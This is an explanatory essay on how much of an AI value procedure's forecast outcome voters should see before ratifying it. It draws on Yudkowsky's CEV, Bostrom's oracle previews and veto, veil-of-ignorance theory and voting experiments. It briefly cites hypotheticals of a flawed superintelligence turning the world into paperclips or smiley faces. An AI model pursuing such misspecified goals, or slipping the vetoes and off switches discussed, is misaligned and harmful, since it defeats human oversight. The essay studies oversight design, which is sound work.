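# Partial-disclosure formats for ratifying AI value procedures

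## What is being ratified, and why show only part of the result?

In some proposals for very advanced AI, the designers would give the AI a value procedure instead of a list of final goals. A value procedure is a method for working out what people would want after more knowledge and reflection, and the AI would then act on the answer. Ratification is a binding vote to accept or reject the procedure before it takes effect. A capable enough AI could forecast what the procedure would produce, so someone has to decide whether voters see all, part or none of that forecast, called the preview, before they vote.

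### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known value procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts from the fact that people can ask for something other than what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this has good reason to think that Fred, in some sense, wants box B. The helper reaches that conclusion by imagining what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This is extrapolation, and hardly anyone would object to it when it supplies a single missing fact.

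CEV applies the same operation to everyone alive, and carries it much further. The AI would model people's minds and work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had done more of our growing up together. It would then act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. Where wishes fail to converge, the AI should hold back. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online account, gives two examples. Nearly all extrapolated people would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. They might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

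"Distance", one of Yudkowsky's measures, matters a good deal for any vote. It is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. At short distance, Fred agrees as soon as someone tells him about box B. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, he can't understand the wish at all. A voter looking at a preview of CEV is in Fred's position and hasn't had that education.

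### What the vote would decide

In a ratifying vote on CEV, voters would accept or reject a method, and those who accept it also accept whatever it leads to, which could be very different from the method itself. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic" because extrapolated humanity's first decision may be to replace it with a constitution, a legislative procedure or some other program, or to shut it down entirely. If voters reject CEV, the fallback applies, which is usually the status quo.

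CEV already contains something like a vote among extrapolated people. Ratification is a separate vote among actual people, with the opinions they hold now. Yudkowsky discusses checks by the programmers or by a single appointed judge, but did not propose a public vote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), writes of an operator, a reviewer and a sponsor. No public vote of this kind is known. Little has been written on the exact question either, so most of the evidence on how voters might behave comes from economics, political science and psychology, and applying it to AI is an inference.

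Some would doubt that a vote is the right test. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that on several plausible views, a decision-making system is desirable because of the quality of its decisions, whether or not the public had a say. On those views, a vote could still be useful, but only if it catches bad procedures, which depends on what the voters know.

### The case for looking

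The simplest reason for a preview is that the procedure may not do what its designers think it does. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. People with good intentions can still make this kind of mistake. His general safety rule is therefore to trust nothing, whether a program or a moral principle, until you see that it works better than you do. Parts that each deserve trust on their own may still fail when they run together.

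Bostrom describes what looking might involve. His example uses two kinds of AI. A sovereign acts on its own in the world in pursuit of long-range aims, while an oracle only answers questions. Before anyone switches on a sovereign that implements CEV, its builders ask an oracle what the sovereign would do. The oracle could

- show pictures of the future;
- give the number of sentient beings alive at different times, with their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being;
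- offer intimate biographies of a few randomly chosen individuals;
- point out features that nobody had thought to ask about.

If the forecast shows a ruined future, the builders scrap the code and try something else. Bostrom requires only that the forecast be better than a human guess, not that it be detailed. He adds that if even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could predict nothing about the code, we would be crazy to run it. For the sake of the example, he assumes that somebody has already built a safe oracle, which is a large assumption because the oracle is also a superintelligence.

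*Superintelligence 15* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a further difficulty. The future is very large and a conversation with an AI is short, so the AI must summarise and choose what to draw to people's attention. It can do this usefully when it knows that some feature might bother them but is unsure how much. If it is wrong about their values and does not know where, it has no reason to mention the details that would make them say no. Even in a "full" preview, where nobody holds anything back on purpose, voters would therefore see only a selection.

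### The case for voting blind

After raising the idea that the programmers might peek at the outcome, Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most would also recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He concludes that any good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us, *because* things will get better. Moral improvement includes changes that people beforehand think are wrong.

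If that is right, voters' horror is poor evidence that a procedure is disastrous. Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but suppose a sound procedure would horrify voters with probability 0.95 and a disastrous one with probability 1. Their horror would then multiply the odds of disaster by only about 1.05. In this example, voters who rejected every procedure that horrified them would reject 95% of the sound ones.

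The argument gives good reason to discount shock at unfamiliar customs, but little reason to discount shock at a dead planet. A solar system full of smiley faces does not resemble anything that the people of 1800 would have seen in 2000. The difficult cases fall between these two, and Yudkowsky gives one himself. A later civilisation might let infants develop into minds quite unlike human adults, on the ground that nobody else is entitled to choose for them. Someone previewing that world would see bereft parents, and could also read wise philosophical justifications for what had happened to their children. It isn't obvious that more detail would help the viewer decide whether this was moral progress or a fault in the program.

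Looking also tempts people to interfere. Arbital describes a hypothetical in which the ancient Greeks build CEV, peek at the result, and are dismayed to find that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. They would want to override it, which would defeat the purpose of the procedure. Arbital also describes a case in which the Greeks refuse on principle to look, their program has a flaw that only shows when a superintelligence runs it, and their world becomes paperclips. The Greeks can't tell beforehand which of these cases they are in.

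Showing only part of the result may also help prevent conflict. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. He thinks careful rival projects would probably agree that they did not know whether they had anything to fight over, and could agree not to care as long as they did not know. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other write a number into an AI, and neither wants a compromise figure, but they could agree to have the AI apply sound scientific method. They would find this easier before the AI has produced its answer, or if it never tells them. Bostrom makes the corresponding point about CEV. Opposing factions may accept the procedure because each is confident that it will prove them right, and a preview would show them whether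 it does.

Yudkowsky applies his own argument to terrorist programmers building a superintelligence. He says he would want them to go on thinking of Islam triumphant, rather than discover that everyone ends up an atheist, so that they are not tempted to meddle. Factions in that state of mind are not impartial. People behind a veil of ignorance do not know which position they will hold under the arrangement they choose, whereas these factions think they do, and most of them are wrong. Both conditions may keep the peace, but only the veil gives anyone a reason to choose fairly.

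Bostrom lists two more drawbacks of previewing the outcome. Designers who want the AI to do whatever is morally right might worry that their sponsors would lose their resolve on seeing the sacrifices this required. That is a poor reason to keep the public uninformed, since it means hiding the sacrifices until after people have agreed to them. His other worry is easier to sympathize with. A future worth having may need some surprise, wildness and unplanned growth, and people who could inspect every detail would keep asking for revisions until the future matched their taste at that moment. A yes-or-no vote removes much of this danger, because voters cannot edit what they see.

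### From limiting the viewer to limiting the view

Both writers take intermediate positions. Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. He leaves the question of whether the judge is necessary to later theory. The principle is that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In a more secretive version on Arbital, a volunteer sits in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nothing else about the forecast gets out. Bostrom thinks it prudent, on balance, to use a preview if one is available. He would give the reviewer a simple veto that could be used only a few times before the whole project ends. He sees ratification mainly as a way to make catastrophic error less likely, and thinks perfecting the details matters much less.

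These designs mostly restrict what the viewer can *do*. That may be enough for one viewer in a sealed room, but it fails with a whole electorate, so a public vote has to restrict what people *see*. Millions of people would keep what they had learned. A bloc, meaning a group of voters who share values and so gain or lose together, would see that it was going to lose. It could then campaign, vote no, or take up arms, and forbidding amendments would stop none of this. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom works through the case of a whole electorate.

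Arbital describes a check in which no living person sees anything. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and has them vote to accept or reject the outcome, after removing any strategic thoughts about what happens if they refuse. If they reject it, the AI tries a version of CEV that leaves out whatever parts of people would override others if given the power, and if that fails too, it shuts down. This protects the peace very well, but the checkers come from the same kind of extrapolation as the outcome they check, so a flaw in how the AI extrapolates people could corrupt both.

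The choice between looking and not looking can be put as a comparison, although neither author writes it down. Let *p* be the probability that the procedure is disastrous, *d* the probability that a preview leads voters to reject it if it is, and *q* the probability that a preview leads them to reject it if it is sound. Let *L* be how much worse than the fallback a disaster would be, and *G* how much better than the fallback a sound procedure would be. Compared with accepting blind, a preview is worth having when

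*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *G*

Suppose there is a 5% chance of disaster, a preview exposes half of all disasters, and faction or shock leads people to reject 30% of sound procedures. The preview is then worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 11 times *G*. Extinction might well meet that condition, particularly if people can repair a rejected procedure and try again, since a wrong rejection then causes little more than delay. Much depends on the fallback. Yudkowsky writes that saying no leaves humanity no worse off, but he also expects that if careful people do nothing, careless ones will sooner or later build an AI that kills everyone. A worse fallback makes *L* smaller and *G* larger, so rejecting a sound procedure does more harm.

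A disclosure format is a rule for which parts of a preview voters see and in what form. A good one would raise *d* without raising *q*. That should be possible if voters can get quality information (how good or bad the result is, whoever gains) without position information (who gains and who loses). The two can be hard to separate, as Bostrom's list of oracle tools shows. The lowest level of well-being in the population is close to pure quality information, but voters who read a biography would learn how good a life is and very likely also which religion survived.

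Four formats are meant to separate them. A coarse summary replaces the forecast with a grade or a few totals that don't name any group. A range across random seeds shows how outcomes vary when the program runs many times, each with a different arbitrary starting number that determines its chance events. A guarantee states a property that every outcome will have, such as a floor of rights or welfare below which no one may fall, without describing any particular outcome. A worst-case preview shows voters the worst outcome found by a deliberate search.

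## What must voters not know for their choice to be impartial?

A format that gave voters quality information without position information would put them behind something like a veil of ignorance. They would have to consider how the procedure treats everyone, because they could end up in anyone's position. Theorists disagree about how much the choosers must not know. Most of them write about imaginary choosers, who can be assumed to lack any knowledge the theory rules out, but real voters know who they are.

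### Three theories of the veil

The economist John Harsanyi used a thin veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that his chooser knows everything about society, including what everyone in it wants, except which person he or she is. Harsanyi has the chooser treat every position as equally likely, so a rational chooser picks the arrangement with the highest average utility, where utility measures how well things go for people by their own preferences. An arrangement with three positions that have utilities of 100, 30 and 30 averages 53.3, so this chooser prefers it to one that gives everyone 50.

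The philosopher John Rawls made the veil much thicker. The parties in his thought experiment do not know their class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, or the history and wealth of their society. They also have no basis for attaching probabilities to positions, so they cannot work out an average. They do know general facts of economics, psychology and biology. They also know that they will need primary social goods, which are useful to people whatever their aims turn out to be. These include basic freedoms, opportunities, money and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. Rawls argues for a rule close to maximin, which ranks arrangements by their worst position. Under maximin, giving three people 50 each beats giving them 100, 30 and 30.

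Rawls hid people's values from them because he wanted principles that people could use to judge desires, including prejudices acquired in a segregated society. Harsanyi's chooser takes desires as they stand, so those prejudices count too. There is a more direct reason to hide moral beliefs when people are choosing an AI's values. The AI might end up acting on one group's values and against another's, so moral beliefs are a large part of a person's position. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks what principles for AI people would choose if they knew neither their social position nor their moral beliefs. He expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want opportunities for human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

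The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock relied on a kind of uncertainty that people already have. Their choosers know who they are and what they want, but they are picking rules for many later decisions and can't tell which side of those decisions they will be on. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, credits Buchanan and Tullock with the idea that this uncertainty leads constitution writers to choose impartially. Of the three veils, only this one could describe living people. But it works best over a long run of decisions, where a group that loses one can win a later one. Ratifying a value procedure may be a single decision with permanent effects, so a bloc that loses might never get another chance.

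### Hiding the outcome from people who know themselves

Vermeule studies what he calls veil rules, which prevent self-interested decisions by making officials uncertain about who will gain. Suppose a decision will affect two people, A and B. Rawls would tell the decision-maker how A and B will fare but hide whether she is A or B. A veil rule in a real constitution usually lets her know that she is A but leaves her uncertain whether A or B will gain more. For example, an official who regulates the stock market puts her assets in a blind trust so that she can't tell which decisions would make her richer. A ratifying vote would likewise have to let voters know who they are and hide part of the outcome.

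The United States Constitution has several such rules. It forbids retroactive criminal laws, so legislators must define a crime before they know who will commit it. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, by which time the members who voted for a raise may have lost their seats.

Vermeule shows how easily a veil can fail by imagining two laws, one that would execute everyone who steals in future and one that would execute everyone who has already stolen. The retroactive law names nobody, and the legislators may have no idea who most of the thieves are, but they can still favour themselves if they know that they and their friends are not among them. A preview of a value procedure could fail in the same way. The statement "hardly anyone practises a religion any more" does not name a bloc, but every religious voter would know that it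 described their own group's decline.

Uncertainty about the distant future may not be enough to make voters impartial. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 argued that they should weigh the interests of all classes and all states fairly, since their own descendants would be scattered among them. Vermeule reports that many delegates from large and small states pursued their short-term interests anyway. People who care mainly about the next few years, and can predict them fairly well, have little reason to be moved by uncertainty about the next few centuries. Voters who could foresee how an AI would treat them in its first decade might also put their short-term interests first.

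Veil rules remove information that people need to decide well, and Vermeule argues that they also make officials less active, because officials do less when they have nothing to gain. He is writing about legislators and presidents, but voters might react similarly. Someone who can't tell whether a procedure would help her may not bother to study the evidence that it works. A format that hides how a procedure would affect each voter therefore has to make it easy to see how well the procedure works.

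### Telling quality from position

Quality information changes every bloc's estimate of its prospects in the same direction, whereas position information raises some estimates and lowers others. News that everyone dies within a year is pure quality information, while news that one bloc's language replaces all the others is nearly pure position information. Most real news about a future would contain some of both. A value procedure adds a further difficulty because blocs judge how good an outcome is *by their own values*. If the AI ends livestock farming, some voters will see a great moral improvement and others the loss of a way of life. They cannot agree on how good the result is without first agreeing on what the procedure was supposed to find out.

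Rawls's primary goods offer a partial solution, although he did not intend them for this purpose. A preview could report how safe, free and prosperous people are, which matters to almost everyone, and leave out what they do with their safety and freedom. This would not satisfy a believer who thinks salvation matters far more than liberty, but it would still expose many of the failures voters most need to catch, such as a dead or enslaved population.

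Vermeule sets a similarly modest aim for constitutional law. Veil rules are meant to prevent decisions that every plausible definition of impartiality condemns, such as the retroactive punishment of political enemies, so lawyers do not have to decide whether Harsanyi or Rawls has the right definition. Part of the ratification problem does not require that decision either, because Harsanyi and Rawls would both reject a procedure that makes everyone worse off and accept one that makes everyone better off. They disagree about procedures that help some people and harm others, and the choice of format can decide the vote on those procedures.

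### The Hirshleifer effect

People can be better off without news about their own future. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed when this happens, using a model of an economy with a single good, corn, and an uncertain future. Two imaginary farmers illustrate the mechanism. One will harvest 80 units in a wet year and 20 in a dry year, and the other will harvest the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, the farmers agree to split the total equally, so each is certain of 50 units.

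If a forecaster announces the weather before the farmers have made their agreement, the lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer faces an even chance of 80 or 20 units of corn. The average is still 50, but they have lost the insurance they both wanted. If they value corn by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less, this gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain 45 units. Each would give up as much as 5 units to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a whole community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider *not* to reveal the future before they trade. He wrote of "distributive risk", and economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect.

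The harm depends on timing and on whether anyone can use the news. Hirshleifer found that once people have made the trades that suit them, they have no overall reason to want or avoid such news. In one of his examples, everyone can invest a unit of corn and get 2½ units back, but must first choose which of two possible futures the investment will pay off in. A public forecast lets people invest for the future it predicts, and this gain may outweigh the added risk.

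Hirshleifer's reasoning also applies to votes, though he was not writing about them. Voters can act on news that a procedure is flawed by rejecting it, just as investors can act on a forecast. News about which bloc wins is of no use to the voters as a group, and it can break up an agreement they would all have accepted before hearing it.

People may still demand such news. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners, each convinced that their own horse is fastest, may still pay for the race together. Voting blocs that are each sure the AI will prove them right could press for a full preview for the same reason.

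### Three blocs and one vote

An invented example shows how each kind of information affects the vote. Three blocs of equal size vote by majority on a value procedure. If they reject it, each keeps a fallback worth 50. If they adopt it and it is sound, one bloc gets 100 and the other two get 30 each, an average of 53.3. Each bloc is equally likely to be the winner. There is a 10% chance that the procedure is flawed, which would leave every bloc with 10. All the voters know these figures, and for now they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected payoff.

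Voters who see no preview expect 0.9 × 53.3 + 0.1 × 10 = 49. This is less than 50, so they reject the procedure.

With a full preview, voters correctly reject a flawed procedure. But they also reject a sound one, because two of the three blocs see that they would fall from 50 to 30 and outvote the third. Everyone gets 50 again, so the preview gains them nothing.

Now suppose voters learn only whether the procedure is flawed. If it is, they reject it. If it isn't, each bloc still has a one-in-three chance of being the winner, so each expects 53.3 and votes yes. Before the announcement, each bloc's expected value is 0.9 × 53.3 + 0.1 × 50 = 53.

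A full preview can also make voters accept a procedure they should reject. If the sound outcome is instead 60, 60 and 20, with everything else the same, the average is 46.7. Blind voters then reject the procedure, and would do so even if they knew it was free of flaws. Under a full preview, two blocs see that they would each gain 10 while the third would lose 30, and they accept it.

| What voters learn before the vote | Expected value if the sound outcome is 100, 30, 30 | Expected value if the sound outcome is 60, 60, 20 |
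|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 (reject) | 50 (reject) |
| Only whether the procedure is flawed | 53 (accept if sound) | 50 (reject) |
| Everything | 50 (reject) | 47 (accept if sound) |

These results arise because a majority vote follows the middle bloc when blocs know their positions, and the average when they know only the quality. The middle bloc gets 30 in one case and 60 in the other. By Harsanyi's standard, a full preview therefore leads to the wrong decision whenever the middle bloc and the average fall on opposite sides of the fallback. The 60, 60, 20 case also shows that a "no flaws found" certificate would not give voters enough information about quality unless they already knew the average, because they might wrongly assume that a procedure that works as designed does more good than harm.

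The blind vote is sensitive to the figures. If the chance of a flaw were below about 7.7%, blind voters would accept the procedure, along with any flaw it had. At 5%, voting blind would be worth 51.2 on average, and learning about flaws would raise this to 53.2. In the original example, all three blocs would also accept blind if each slightly overestimated its chance of winning, at 35% instead of 33.3%. Voters may also differ in how well they can guess their places, a problem that the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik analysed for economic reforms.

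Hirshleifer's point about timing suggests another remedy. Before anyone sees a preview, the blocs could sign a contract to share the total equally. A sound outcome of 100, 30 and 30 would then give each of them 53.3, and all three would vote for it even after a full preview. They would all reject 60, 60 and 20. This contract would insure the blocs against unequal outcomes, so nobody would need to hide anything. But it probably isn't possible for much of what a value procedure would decide, and withholding position information is a substitute for it. Blocs can't share a religion's survival the way they can share money, and it is hard to see who could enforce the contract against a bloc whose values a superintelligence had adopted.

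### If voters dislike risk

Assuming that voters are risk-neutral is convenient, but most people are more cautious when the stakes are high. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple way to allow for this. It judges automated decisions, such as salary predictions, by the expected utility of a randomly chosen person who is averse to risk. A benefit *b* has utility *b* to the power α, where α = 1 means indifference to risk and smaller positive values mean more caution.

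Their measure can rank an unequal model above an equal one. In one of their examples, a model that gives five people 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3 ranks above one that gives everybody 0.8, because the worst-off person loses only 0.02 and the others gain much more. If two models have the same average, the more equal one always ranks higher.

Under the formula, voters in the three-bloc example accept the sound procedure only if α is above about 0.64. At α = 0.5, the square-root rule that the farmers used, an equal chance of being in the bloc that gets 100 or either of the two that get 30 is worth as much as a certain 48.8. That is less than voters would get by rejecting the procedure, so they would turn it down even if they knew it was sound, and learning about flaws would be worth nothing to them. At the same level of caution, however, they would accept if the two losing blocs got 32 each instead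 of 30. For cautious voters, a small improvement in the worst outcomes can therefore matter more than any change in what is disclosed to them.

All of this assumes that the payoffs are something like income. If they are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, they already reflect people's attitudes to risk, and correcting for caution again would count it twice. It's hard to know which reading suits a forecast of an AI's effects, since nobody has a scale for measuring them.

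Maximin voters are the most cautious kind. When every bloc has the same fallback of 50, a maximin voter behind the veil accepts a procedure only if the worst-off bloc gets at least 50. No bloc would have a reason to oppose such a procedure, even if it knew its position. Hiding who wins therefore helps maximin voters only by protecting them from a majority that would impose 60, 60 and 20. The case for separating quality from position is strongest for people who would accept some risk of loss for a good enough chance of gain.

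### What the losers could say afterwards

Suppose the three blocs learn only that the procedure is sound. They accept it, and two of them fall from 50 to 30. Lawyers can judge a rule ex ante, before its effects are known, or ex post, looking back on them. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide for law students, presents this as a difference in normative perspective, meaning that it affects whether a rule seems good. All three blocs took a gamble that was fair ex ante and worth more than the fallback, but ex post two of them are worse off and can add that somebody could have warned them.

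The theorists of the veil did not write about votes with a hidden forecast, so the strength of this complaint has to be argued by analogy. A person who buys a lottery ticket at fair odds has no grievance when it loses. Nor do card players who bet after the deal, as long as nobody has looked at the cards. But if the dealer has looked and keeps taking bets, the losers do have a grievance. By the same reasoning, the complaint is weaker if no official has seen who wins. It is also weaker if the voters themselves chose the disclosure format beforehand and understood why it hid their positions.

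Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's defenders reply that the thought experiment is meant only to help people see what their own convictions about justice commit them to, not to create obligations. A ratifying vote avoids the objection only for those who vote yes, because they actually agree to the procedure. In the example, all three blocs agree because they have the same odds and the same attitude to risk. In a real electorate, some people would vote no, lose the vote, and then lose under the procedure as well. Other voters' consent would not justify that result to them.

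Hiding voters' positions can make a vote impartial, but it does not limit how much the losers can lose. Suppose a procedure gives one of three equal blocs 1,000 and the other two nothing. The average is 333, so risk-neutral voters behind the veil would accept it, even though it would ruin two-thirds of the population. Ex ante consent seems a fairly good answer to people who end up with 30 instead of 50, but a bad one to people who end up with nothing, even if they once had a one-in-three chance of winning.

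### Two tests for a disclosure format

A format reveals a procedure's quality if voters would probably see something different when the procedure is flawed than when it is sound, and if they can tell whether a sound procedure is better on average than the fallback. A format that discloses nothing fails this test.

A disclosure format hides position if each bloc, after seeing what the format shows, gives itself the same chance of winning as before. A full preview does not meet this condition.

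Few formats will pass both tests perfectly, so it is useful to know how far a format can fall short before the vote fails. In the example with 100, 30 and 30, an inspection that gave no false alarms would need to catch only more than a quarter of flawed procedures. Voters told that it had found nothing would then put the chance of a flaw below 7.7% and accept the procedure. There is much less room for error in hiding voters' positions. Even if voters are certain that the procedure is sound, a bloc votes yes only if it puts its chance of winning at two in seven (about 29%) or better. A hint that raised one bloc's chance from 33% to 44%, and cut each of the other two from 33% to 28%, would be enough to defeat a procedure that all three had wanted.

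## Do people choose differently when they do not know their place?

Experimenters can put people partly behind a veil of ignorance by having them choose a rule before they learn how much they will earn under it. Most of these experiments are about money, so any conclusion we draw from them about ratifying a value procedure is an inference.

### Choosing a rule for dividing income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 sessions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In each session, five students considered four rules for dividing income:

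- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to Rawls's rule;
- make the average income as high as possible, which is Harsanyi's;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum that the group sets;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between richest and poorest.

In the standard version, students first worked alone with complete examples like this one.

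| Distribution | Average | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,750 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 |
| 2 | $19,150 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 |
| 3 | $19,850 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 |
| 4 | $18,050 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, give the chances of landing in the five classes, from highest to lowest, as 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%. The averages in the table are weighted by these chances. Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of $14,000 selects distribution 3, where the average is $900 lower than in distribution 1 and the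 lowest income is $2,000 higher.

After a comprehension test, each student played four paid rounds. In each round, they chose a rule, then drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what the other rules would have paid them. In these rounds, the students knew each distribution and its average, but not the exact chances of landing in each class.

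In the group phase, the experimenters told the students only that a set of distributions existed and that these might look nothing like the examples. They did not say how many there were or what they contained. The experimenters would select the distributions that fitted the group's rule, draw one of them, and assign each student to a class at random. Under this form of partial disclosure, the students knew what each rule did and had seen it work on examples, but they had no forecast of the outcome.

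Of the 81 groups that settled on a rule, 63 (78%) chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximise the average alone, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. In their discussions, students said that nobody should starve, but that people should have a reason to work and a chance to become rich. They agreed less about how high the minimum should be. It averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and $19,700 in Warsaw.

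The students still knew who they were, and one told the group, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money". Even so, Frohlich and Oppenheimer could not predict a group's choice from its members' backgrounds. The members' attitudes to redistribution predicted it only weakly.

Two features of the design made agreement easier than it would be in a ratifying vote. First, groups usually talked for about 25 minutes. Most groups (83) had to agree unanimously, and the seven of these that failed were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters ended discussion after five minutes. Second, a group that failed to agree received a distribution drawn at random from the whole set, so nobody had an existing income to defend. When the fallback is the status quo, voters know how well they are doing under it, and those doing well have more to lose by accepting a gamble.

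### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, put a similar choice to 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, with some members in dense fields and others in sparse ones, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or maximize the number of trees collected by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards.

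Participants who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst-off. In the first study, with 239 people, their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high as those of participants who knew their field. In two later 890-person studies, the ratios were 2.6 and 2.2, which are probably better estimates of the effect. If half of the informed participants had chosen to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of the uninformed ones did. Participants had only two options, so we cannot tell how many would have preferred a high average with a guaranteed minimum, the favourite of the student groups.

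A cautious person might help the worst-off just to insure against getting a bad field. Weidinger and colleagues tested this by comparing choices behind the veil with participants' answers to questionnaires. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices. Political orientation accounted for 2.5% on a liberal–conservative scale and 1% on a left–right scale. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. This probably overstates the influence of fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing and "it was fairer" is an easy way to justify helping the worst-off. But the weak link with risk attitudes suggests that expected payoffs, even adjusted for caution, may predict votes poorly.

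The fifth study matters most for designing a disclosure format. Participants saw bar charts of the outcomes, as in the first study, but the principles were labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of being described in words. The veil no longer had a significant effect on their choices. With 235 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the first study was about the same size and found a large one. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than informed ones when explaining their choices, so the veil seems to have affected their reasoning. But that reasoning may change their choices only when the principles are described in words. If so, whoever writes the ballot could change the result without revealing anything about who wins.

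### When the veil favours the greater number

In other experiments, the veil makes people favour the largest total benefit. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, had participants do a short exercise before judging a moral dilemma. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, and said what they would want out of self-interest. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of survival, and not pushing a one-in-six chance. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise. The exercise had similar effects on judgments about a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars, and on a real donation to either a more or a less effective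 charity.

These results are compatible with those of Weidinger and colleagues. In the pushing dilemma, somebody dies whether or not anyone pushes, so a chooser who looks only at the worst position has no reason to prefer either option. In the tree-harvesting task, helping the worst-off reduced the total harvest. What people choose behind a veil therefore depends on the trade-off they face, and a result from one kind of decision may not hold for another.

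Huang and colleagues also checked whether the arithmetic alone could explain the effect. In the self-driving car dilemma, the car can kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which required as much calculation but was not impartial. They were less willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people.

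Such answers do not always show concern for everyone's good. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* compared people's answers to such dilemmas with their views on matters such as giving much of their income to charity. People who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not hold more impartial views on the other questions. Huang and colleagues' donation task is stronger evidence on this point because it involved real money.

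The exercise could be useful in a ratifying vote because officials would not have to hide anything. They could ask voters who already know their position to imagine being equally likely to belong to each bloc. However, most participants had no personal stake in the situation they judged, and voters who expect to lose could easily do the exercise and then vote for their own side.

### After people learn their place

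To test whether support for a rule lasts, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had some groups of students do paid work under the rule they chose. Before choosing, these students knew that their income would depend on a task, but not what the task was. They had to correct spelling mistakes in dense prose by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Pay rose steeply with the number of corrections, and the experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring everyone else up to the guaranteed minimum.

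Before the work began, 68 of 105 students ranked the rule with a guaranteed minimum first, and 66 did so after three rounds of work and tax. Of the 101 students whose satisfaction could be compared over time, 21 were more satisfied with the rule at the end than at the start, and 18 were less satisfied. Satisfaction did not fall among the students who paid the tax.

It is unclear how much of this stability came from choosing behind a veil, because support was also stable in groups where the experimenters imposed the rule. Students who helped choose the rule were more satisfied at first, but the difference was no longer significant after the third round. The kind of vote may also matter, because students' confidence in their rankings rose during the work in groups that decided unanimously and stayed the same in groups that decided by majority. This comparison is weak, since only about 25 students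 were in the majority groups, but it is relevant because a public ratification would almost certainly be a majority vote.

Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a reason to change their minds by randomly assigning each a new field after the harvest and asking them to choose a principle again, this time knowing the field. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, now had a good field and stood to gain by switching. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Most participants who had chosen to maximise the total and now had a bad field switched, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

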